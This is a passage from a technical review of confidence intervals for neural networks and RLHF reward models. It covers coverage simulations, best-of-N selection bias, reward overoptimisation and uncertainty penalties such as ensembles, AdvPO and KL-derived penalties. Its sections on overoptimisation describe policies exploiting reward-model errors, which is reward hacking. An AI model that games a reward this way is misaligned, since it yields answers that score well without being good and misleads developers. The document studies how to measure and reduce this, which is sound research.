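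Other methods generate new labels and retrain on them. *Confidence Interval Construction and Conditional Variance Estimation with Dense ReLU Networks* (Madrid Padilla, Madrid Padilla and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that divides the data into four parts. One network learns the function from the first part, and another learns the noise variance from the errors on the second. The procedure then adds resampled noise to the first network's predictions on the third part and retrains 2,500 times. The average of 1,000 of these refits is the centre of the interval. The fourth part measures prediction error, which helps set the half-width.

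The simulations had 2 to 10 inputs, 20,000 to 100,000 observations and two hidden layers of 64 units. The method's nominal 95% intervals covered the true function 95% to 96% of the time. A second version, which sets two constants from the data, covered it 94% to 97% of the time. Three competing methods did worse. Intervals from percentiles of the same kind of refits covered it 13% to 39% of the time, the pairs bootstrap 53% to 96%, and NeuBoots, a faster bootstrap, 50% to 95%.

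The competitors' results need caution, as one of the two-input settings with 20,000 observations shows.

| Method | 90% intervals | 95% intervals | 99% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed method | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Proposed method, second version | 91% | 96% | 99% |
| Percentiles of refits to generated labels | 53% | 13% | 21% |
| Pairs bootstrap | 89% | 54% | 45% |
| NeuBoots | 89% | 50% | 48% |

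A 99% percentile interval contains the 90% interval from the same refits, so its coverage can't be lower. A fall from 89% to 45% over 100 datasets is too large to be chance, so either something besides the confidence level differed between the runs or the figures contain an error. The pairs bootstrap also did far better in Meng and Li's simulations, so its failure here doesn't settle whether it works for small networks.

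The proposed method has a problem of its own. Its half-width is

2√( a/(αB) ) + b,

where α is 0.05, B is now the 1,000 refits in the average, and b is 1/(100 log²n), or 0.0001 at n = 20,000. The term a is the held-out error minus the estimated noise variance, plus a safety margin that depends on n and on the largest label in the data. The first two largely cancel, so most of a comes from the margin, which at n = 20,000 is at least 0.14 times the square of the largest label. Quadrupling B nearly halves the interval, although the developer has no new data and the original network's error is unchanged. The guarantee takes effect only once n is so large that the network's error is tiny. At realistic sample sizes, the good coverage belongs to the choice of 1,000 refits and may not carry over to 10,000. The intervals were also wide, at 14% to 33% of the function's whole range.

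*Deep Bootstrap* (Chang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) generates labels with a diffusion model. The model learns only the distribution of the label for a given input, whereas Liang and Ma's diffusion bootstrap also generates inputs. The method estimates the function by averaging many generated labels. To measure how much this estimate varies, it generates a new label for every original input, retrains the diffusion model on the original inputs and new labels, and repeats this 200 times. With five input variables, the 95% intervals covered 94.8% of test points for one function and 94.5% for another.

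Those percentages, however, are shares of 2,500 test points for one fitted model, not of repeated samples. If the errors at all points moved together, one sample would show coverage near 0% or 100% and would be weak evidence about the procedure. In the second example, the root-mean-square error was 0.117 and the average half-width was 0.145. If the errors were normal with the same spread at every point, coverage would be only 78%. The errors must therefore vary greatly in size between points, and an average is a poor guide to the points with the largest errors.

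Chang and colleagues prove that the distribution of the bootstrap errors approaches that of the true errors. This does not establish coverage, because both distributions shrink towards zero as data accumulate and would become close even if one were always ten times as wide as the other. The coverage theorem therefore also assumes that the two distributions agree after rescaling, which is most of what is needed for a valid interval.

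### Estimating only how to combine the networks

A developer can avoid most of the retraining by training a few networks once and estimating only how much weight each should get. Benevedes and Thaler (2025), in *Frequentist Uncertainties on Neural Density Ratios with $w_i f_i$ Ensembles*, do this for a problem in particle physics: estimating how much more likely an observation is under one distribution than under another. Their model for the logarithm of this ratio is

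w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + …,

where each f is a trained network and the weights w are fitted to data. Classical formulas are impractical for the many weights inside the networks, but they can work for the few combination weights.

For reward models, this means fitting a linear head whose features are the scores of, say, ten trained reward models. With 12,000 held-out comparisons for fitting the ten weights, p/n is below 0.001 and the classical theorem needs no correction for dimension. Benevedes and Thaler report that their intervals had the desired coverage in a Gaussian example with a known ratio and in simulated collider data, where they estimated the proportion of jets that came from quarks.

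The guarantee requires that some weighting of the networks reproduces the true ratio and that the networks count as fixed, which separate training data can ensure. Benevedes and Thaler therefore classify errors from a network's limited training data or random initialisation as mismodelling, which the interval does not include. Fitted weights can reduce these errors if the networks make different mistakes, but not if they all make the same one.

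### A coverage experiment for reward models

None of these simulations used a language model. *RewardUQ* tested large reward models, but only against average win rates, which can't show whether a particular interval contains the true reward difference.

A researcher can make the true value known by replacing the annotators with a gold reward model, an existing reward model whose scores count as the truth. The experiment would have five steps:

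1. Rescale the gold scores so that reward differences have a variance of about 5, which makes simulated annotators disagree about as often as real ones.
2. Collect 62,000 new pairs of answers and draw one vote for each from the Bradley-Terry probabilities.
3. Train a reward model with the usual recipe and a new seed, and compute intervals for the reward differences of 1,000 fixed test pairs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 100 times.
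5. For each test pair, count how many of the 100 intervals contain the gold difference.

The whole experiment needs 6.2 million training pairs but no human labels, because a language model can write the answers and the gold model supplies the votes. The researcher should report the coverage of each test pair as well as the average. If a pair's true coverage is 95%, there is only about a 1% chance that fewer than 90 of its 100 intervals contain the true value, so finding many more than 1% of pairs below 90 would reveal a real failure. Grouping the pairs, for instance by the difference in length between the two answers, would show where the failure occurs.

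The computing time depends mainly on how many runs one set of intervals requires. The table is based on an 8-billion-weight model, one pass through the data, 1,000 tokens per pair, six arithmetic operations per weight per token, and a processor that performs 400 trillion operations per second. Under these assumptions, one full run takes about two processor-hours.

| Method | Runs per repetition | Runs in total | Equivalent runs on all 62,000 pairs | Processor-hours |
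|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervals, only the estimates | 1 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| HulC with six parts | 6 | 600 | 100 | 200 |
| Ensemble of ten | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Bootstrap with 200 refits | 200 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Subsampled ensemble with 1,400 subsets | 1,400 | 140,000 | 46,000 | 92,000 |

The figure in the last row is a minimum, because that method's theorem requires far more than 1,400 networks at this sample size. A model with 1 billion weights would need an eighth of the compute, and linear heads on frozen features need even less.

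The first row is the best place to start. For each test pair, the bias is the average of the 100 estimates minus the gold difference, and the true standard error is the standard deviation of those estimates. These two numbers determine the coverage an interval would have if its standard error were exactly right. If the bias is large, that coverage is well below 95%, and estimating the standard error better won't raise it. With 100 runs, the bias estimate is accurate to about a tenth of the standard error. This test would take about 200 processor-hours and show whether bias is the main obstacle for reward models, as it was in Meng and Li's simulations.

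The gold model should come from a different family than the models under test. If it were built on the same pretrained network, they could probably learn its reward unusually easily, which would make the bias too small. The simulated votes also follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and come from a single shared reward, so good coverage would be necessary but not sufficient for trusting intervals based on human comparisons.

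## Does coverage survive optimisation against the reward model?

Suppose that one true reward exists and that a reward model's 95% intervals contain it 95% of the time. This guarantee applies to answers chosen without using their scores. Best-of-N picks the answer with the highest score, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to write high-scoring answers. A score can be high because the answer is good or because the model overestimates its reward. Optimisation therefore favours overestimated answers, and the intervals for the answers it selects miss the true reward more than 5% of the time. How much more depends on how strong the optimisation is and how much the candidate answers' errors are shared.

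### The winner's error

If N equally good answers to one prompt have scores with independent normal errors and the same standard error, the answer with the largest error gets the highest score. Its 95% interval contains the true reward only if all N errors are below 1.96 standard errors. For large N, the probability that the interval contains the true reward is about 0.975ᴺ.

| Answers N | Average overestimate of the winner, in standard errors | Coverage of its 95% interval |
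|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 95% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 67% |
| 128 | 2.6 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | almost 0 |

With two answers the coverage is still exactly 95%, but nearly all the misses are now overestimates.

Equally good answers are the worst case. If the true rewards vary too, part of a high score is deserved. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for normal rewards with variance V_X and independent normal errors with variance V_Z. When a score is one unit above average, the expected true reward is V_X/(V_X + V_Z) above average, and the rest is error. For the best of 128 answers this gives:

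| Standard deviation of the true rewards, in standard errors | Average overestimate of the winner, in standard errors | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 | 4% |
| 1 | 1.8 | 57% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 88% |
| 4.6 | 0.5 | 92% |

The last row corresponds to a linear head with 2,048 features and 62,000 comparisons. If true reward differences have variance 5, their standard deviation is 2.24, which is 4.6 times the classical standard error of a difference (about 0.48). Selection alone would then do little harm. But 128 answers from one language model probably differ less in quality than the pairs in a training set, which would lower the ratio and put this case further up the table.

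### Errors that answers share

A linear head uses the same ŵ for every score, so its errors are not independent. The error for an answer with features φ is (ŵ − w)·φ. If the errors for every pair of answers have correlation ρ, each error is the sum of a common part and a separate part, and the separate part has 1 − ρ of the variance. The common part shifts all the scores equally, so it doesn't affect which answer wins. When the answers are equally good, a correlation of 0.5 gives the same result as the second row of the table above (57%), and 0.9 gives the same result as the third (88%).

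This improvement disappears for reward differences, the only quantity that comparisons determine. Suppose a developer wants an interval for the winner's lead over a reference answer fixed in advance. The part of the error common to all answers cancels from both the lead and its standard error, so if the answers are equally good, coverage is 57% whatever the correlation.

Having answers that differ in few directions helps more. If 128 answers differ only in length, every error in a reward difference comes from the weight on length, so the interval for the winner's lead fails only when the interval for that weight fails, which happens 5% of the time. Coverage is lower when an optimiser can combine several features freely, because it can find the combination with the largest standardised error. In the worst case, coverage is 85% with two features and 5% with ten.

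### Covering every answer at once

An interval that stays valid under any selection has to cover all the answers simultaneously. With V as the covariance matrix of ŵ, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives, for every φ,

|(ŵ − w)·φ| ≤ √( (ŵ − w)ᵀ V⁻¹ (ŵ − w) ) · √( φᵀVφ ).

The first factor is the same for all answers, and the second is the answer's standard error. The square of the first factor follows a chi-square distribution with p degrees of freedom. For 2,048 features, the 95th percentile of that distribution is about 2,154, so the multiplier on the standard error is √2,154 ≈ 46 instead of 1.96. The multiplier is 65 for 4,096 features and 112 for the 12,288 features that Liu, Shi and Sun list for GPT-3. With a standard error of 0.48, a multiplier of 46 makes the interval for a reward difference ±22, far wider than the differences themselves.

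A much smaller multiplier is enough for best-of-128. If each of the 128 intervals is allowed a miss rate of 0.05/128, they all hold together at least 95% of the time, with a multiplier of 3.55. Reinforcement learning isn't limited to a short list of answers. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10⁹⁴⁰ different 200-token answers, and splitting the 5% among them gives a multiplier of 66, which is worse than 46.

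### The cautious best-of-N rule

Liu, Lu and Sun prove a guarantee for the rule that returns the answer with the highest lower confidence bound. Suppose the true head lies within q standard errors of ŵ in every direction. Then the chosen answer's true reward is at least its lower bound. That bound is at least as high as the best answer's lower bound, which is at most 2q standard errors below the best answer's true reward. The loss is therefore at most 2q times the best answer's standard error (the published constant is 3), and it shrinks like 1/√n. This bound holds even if the head scores the poor candidates very inaccurately.

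The theorem's guarantee depends on q, which is written as a normal quantile, q = q_(1−α/2), as in an interval for one answer. But the theorem establishes only that some suitable α exists. Liu, Lu and Sun note that α depends on the number of features, the number of annotator characteristics and the permitted failure rate. For 2,048 features and 95% confidence, q has to be 46, which corresponds to an α of about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰. At α = 0.05, where q is 1.96, the region of plausible heads almost never contains the true one, so a developer who uses 1.96 gets a cautious rule without the theorem's probability attached. For a fixed list of 128 candidates, a q of 3.55 would be enough for the three steps to work on one prompt.

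A second problem with the printed bound is that it averages the best answers' feature vectors over prompts before computing a standard error. Opposite vectors cancel, so the bound can be zero while the rule still makes mistakes. The three steps instead support computing a standard error for each prompt and then averaging, which gives a larger value.

Liu, Lu and Sun tested the rule with the head they had fitted to PRISM. They used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to generate 128 answers to each of 805 prompts, and took the gold scores from a separate reward model, Eurus-RM-7B.

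| Candidates N | Ordinary best-of-N | Cautious best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

They also added caution to three variants of best-of-N that penalise short answers or answers unlike the model's usual output. Across all four versions and five values of N, caution raised the gold score in 17 of 20 comparisons. In the variant with a Kullback-Leibler penalty, it lowered the score at N = 60 and N = 128. The paper gives no standard errors. All 20 comparisons use the same prompts, so they are much weaker evidence than 20 separate experiments.

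In the table, ordinary best-of-N and the cautious rule each lost 50 points between N = 40 and N = 128. Stopping at 40 candidates would have helped about nine times as much as using the cautious rule at 128. Caution may have helped so little because the standard errors hardly vary, as the two almost equally wide PRISM intervals suggest. Subtracting nearly the same amount from every score rarely changes which candidate wins.

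### Why the true reward can fall

Normal errors of equal size can't explain a loss of 50 points, because Gao and colleagues' formula implies that the expected true reward would keep rising with the score, only more slowly. But they found that the true reward eventually falls, an effect they call overoptimisation.

Their experiment became the model for later ones. A gold reward model with 6 billion weights replaced the annotators and labelled 100,000 pairs, always preferring the answer with the higher gold score. Gao and colleagues trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion weights on 90% of these labels and then optimised against them. Let d be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. The gold reward followed

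d(α − βd) for best-of-N and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

with constants α and β that depend on the reward model. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β). For best-of-N the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, or 3.9 at N = 128. They chose the first formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it up to N = 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the second formula also fits DPO and similar methods.

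Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike the training data, on which the reward model is less reliable. In a simple example, 9,900 of 10,000 answers are ordinary, with accurate scores and true rewards that have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other 100 are strange, with a true reward of −1 and scores that have a standard error of 3. The highest score is about 3.9 among the ordinary answers and about 6.5 among the strange ones. A strange answer therefore scores highest more than 99% of the time, and the top-scoring answer's true reward averages about −1. With only ten draws, there are usually no strange answers, and that average is about 1.5.

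More data helps less than the classical standard error suggests. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the true rewards of different answers as independent normal variables with standard deviation s. If M comparisons are available and the KL divergence is at most K, no method can raise the average true reward by more than

s √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

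where p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit comes from the divergence. The second arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data carry no information about any others. With p = 1, going from 62,000 comparisons to 26 million raises the second limit by 23%, while the classical standard error falls by a factor of 20.

They tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-weight gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion weights, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model they found the best N up to 8,192. With the smallest model and noiseless labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variance in the peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for √M. Growth proportional to log M fitted almost as well (99.0%), and slightly better with noisy labels, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the square root. The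 theory also leaves out generalisation, since real features let a reward model generalise to answers that nobody compared.

### Penalties from ensembles

If overoptimisation favours answers with uncertain scores, subtracting something for uncertainty should reduce it. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three ways of combining an ensemble's scores:

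- The mean. One member with a large overestimate can still pull the policy towards a bad answer.
- The lowest score. This protects the policy as long as at least one member does not overestimate the answer.
- The mean minus λ times the variance among members, with λ tuned by the developer.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) cites Coste and colleagues' finding that the two cautious rules reduced reward hacking. It also cites a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that using the lowest score can do worse than using the mean when an ensemble is small or its members are too similar.

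Eisenstein and colleagues found that a policy optimised against one reward model did not improve when scored by another trained on the same data, which makes relying on a single model risky. Ensembles did better than single models in reinforcement learning and best-of-N, but did not eliminate reward hacking. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a matching theoretical result. As an ensemble grows, the resulting policy approaches the policy for the true reward if the members are unbiased, or the policy for the biased average if they share a bias.

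### An adversary inside the confidence region

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, replace the ensemble with an interval from the reward model's last layer. Their uncertainty for an answer with features φ is

b √( φᵀ M⁻¹ φ ), where M = λI + Σ φφᵀ,

and the sum runs over both answers of every training pair. This is cheap, since M needs inverting only once.

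It has no known coverage, because the derivation assumes an infinitely wide network and the theorem leaves b and another constant unspecified. The matrix M is also computed as if each answer's reward had been measured directly. Comparisons measure only differences in reward, so M overstates the information about any feature shared by both answers in a pair.

Zhang and colleagues' measure nevertheless correlated positively with the gap between estimated and gold reward on both datasets, dialogue and summarisation. They used a 13-billion-parameter Llama model as the gold reward and a 7-billion-parameter one as the reward model, and recorded answers every ten steps of reinforcement learning. The correlation was weaker for an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models, and it was negative on summarisation.

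Their training method, AdvPO, maximises the reward under the worst head in the confidence region. Let g be the policy's average feature vector minus the average for a set of reference answers. The smallest value of w·g over the region is

ŵ·g − b √( gᵀ M⁻¹ g ).

Averaging before taking the norm is correct here because one adversarial w applies to all prompts. The norm of an average is never larger than the average of the norms, so AdvPO is less pessimistic than a separate penalty for each answer. Subtracting the reference answers also removes the arbitrary zero point of the scores.

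For the final test, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on human comparisons and used human raters together with GPT-4 to judge the resulting policies. The table shows the percentage of wins and losses for AdvPO; the rest were ties. PPO is the standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Opponent | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31–20 | 75–18 |
| PPO with reference answers | 35.5–25 | 55–39 |
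| A penalty on each answer, same uncertainty measure | 36–24.5 | 67–30 |
| A penalty on each answer, ensemble of three 7-billion-weight models | 29.3–21.9 | 60–33 |
| AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5–30.5 | 74–17 |

AdvPO won every comparison, but on summaries much of its advantage came from the reference answers. Its margin fell from 57 points to 16 against a version of PPO that also had them.

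### A penalty set by the KL coefficient

Most uncertainty penalties have a coefficient that the developer tunes. Hahami and colleagues derive one from the objective that developers already use, expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. (This β is the penalty coefficient, not the constant in the overoptimisation curves.) They treat the reward of an answer as a random variable with distribution P and let an adversary replace P with any other distribution Q, at a cost of β times the divergence of Q from P. The adversary's best choice leaves an effective reward of

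−β log E[ e^(−r/β) ],

which for a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ² equals

μ − σ²/(2β).

When β is large, the formula gives the ensemble's mean score, and as β approaches zero, it gives the lowest score. The variance penalty lies between them, with λ = 1/(2β). Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's coefficient equal to the policy's for simplicity, and they report no experiments. They also show that a Bayesian calculation without an adversary gives μ + σ²/(2β), which adds a bonus for uncertainty, so the minus sign in the variance penalty comes from the decision to be cautious.

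Another argument for the same penalty starts from the best policy under this objective, which gives each answer a weight proportional to its original probability times e^(score/β). If the score has a normally distributed error with variance σ², the error multiplies the average weight by e^(σ²/(2β²)). With β = 0.1, an answer with a standard error of 0.5 gets on average about 160,000 times the weight of an equally good one with a standard error of 0.1. Subtracting σ²/(2β) from the score cancels this factor exactly.

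The penalty does not restore coverage. If errors of equal size are independent across a very large number of answers, the reward model overscores the policy's answers by σ²/β on average, and the penalty removes half of that. Ordinary 95% intervals around the unpenalised scores then cover 83% of the policy's answers when σ = β and 15% when σ = 3β.

Fixing λ also makes the size of σ matter. A tuned λ can compensate for standard errors that are all too small by the same factor, but with λ = 1/(2β), halving σ cuts the penalty to a quarter. Small ensembles estimate σ² poorly. Hahami and colleagues put the relative error at 71% for five members. The normal formula can also penalise too heavily. If eight members score an answer 1 and two score it −1, the penalised score at β = 0.1 is about −3, which is lower than any member's score, while the exact formula gives −0.84.

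### When the plain estimate is enough

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that a developer can optimise the estimated reward as it stands ("greedily"), without a penalty for uncertainty. The proof depends on keeping the KL term in the objective. With rewards between 0 and 1 and η = 1/β, the best policy for any reward function changes each answer's probability, relative to the reference policy, by a factor between e^(−η) and e^η, so it can't concentrate on a few overestimated answers. Near the optimum, the loss also grows with the square of the reward error, so small errors cause little loss.

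The theorem assumes that the true reward belongs to a finite set of N_R candidate functions and that the comparisons cover the original model's answers. A coefficient C measures the coverage and equals 1 when the training pairs come from that model. The policy is then within ε of the best one, with probability 1 − δ, if the number of comparisons is at least

6η e^(2η+1) C log(N_R/δ) / ε.

With a million candidate functions, C = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the formula requires about 200,000 comparisons at η = 1, which is realistic, but about 10¹⁴ at η = 10. Zhu and colleagues' example, in which the greedy choice loses at least 0.1 at every sample size, does not contradict the theorem, because the example has no KL term. Ordinary best-of-N also lacks one. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, which used six possible answers and η = 1, greedy sampling did almost as well as methods that add a bonus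 for uncertainty. The simulations did not compare it with pessimistic methods.

The limit on probability ratios also limits how much coverage can be lost. If intervals miss 5% of the original model's answers on average, they miss at most 5% × e^η of the optimised policy's answers, or 13.6% at η = 1. For other reward scales, η is the range of the scores divided by β. A developer can compensate by using wider intervals. At η = 10, a multiplier of 4.7 keeps the average miss rate below 5%, far less than the 46 needed to cover every possible answer. This calculation relies on the normal approximation holding far into the tails, where nobody has tested it for reward models.

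### A useful penalty without correct coverage

A penalty doesn't need standard errors as accurate as an interval does, because it only has to be larger for answers with larger errors, and tuning its coefficient can correct the overall scale. In the example with 100 strange answers, subtracting 1.96 correct standard errors reduces how often a strange answer wins from more than 99% to about 2%, and raises the average true reward from −1 to 3.8. If the reported standard errors are half as large as they should be, strange answers still win 38% of the time, but the average true reward is 2.0. The penalty therefore recovers most of the loss, even though the intervals for strange answers would cover the true reward only 67% of the time without selection. Zhang and colleagues' results on real language models suggest the same.

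Pan and colleagues use interval widths similarly. They modify GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and standardises their scores within the group, by giving answers with wide conformal intervals less influence. In their illustration, standard GRPO most strongly encourages a padded answer that scores 20 in a group with a mean of 9, and slightly discourages a good answer that scores 8. Optimisation undermines their coverage guarantee, but the widths can still identify unreliable scores.

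This kind of penalty doesn't help when an error leaves the interval's width unchanged. If the strange answers in the example had scores 8 too high and a reported standard error of zero, they would be chosen every time, with or without the penalty.

A developer who wants to report how good the selected answers are needs labels that played no part in the selection. One way is to split the comparisons, fit one head on each half, pick the winner with the first head and compute the interval from the second. The second head's errors are independent of the choice, so the winner's interval has the same coverage as any other, but halving the data makes the standard error about 41% larger. After reinforcement learning, annotators can compare the new policy's answers with the old one's, which gives an ordinary interval for the average win rate. New labels can also improve the policy. Gao and colleagues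 calculate that dividing the optimisation into k rounds, with a reward model trained on fresh labels in each, would add βd log k to the final gold reward, where β is again the constant in their curve. This assumes that the constants stay the same and the distances d add up across rounds.
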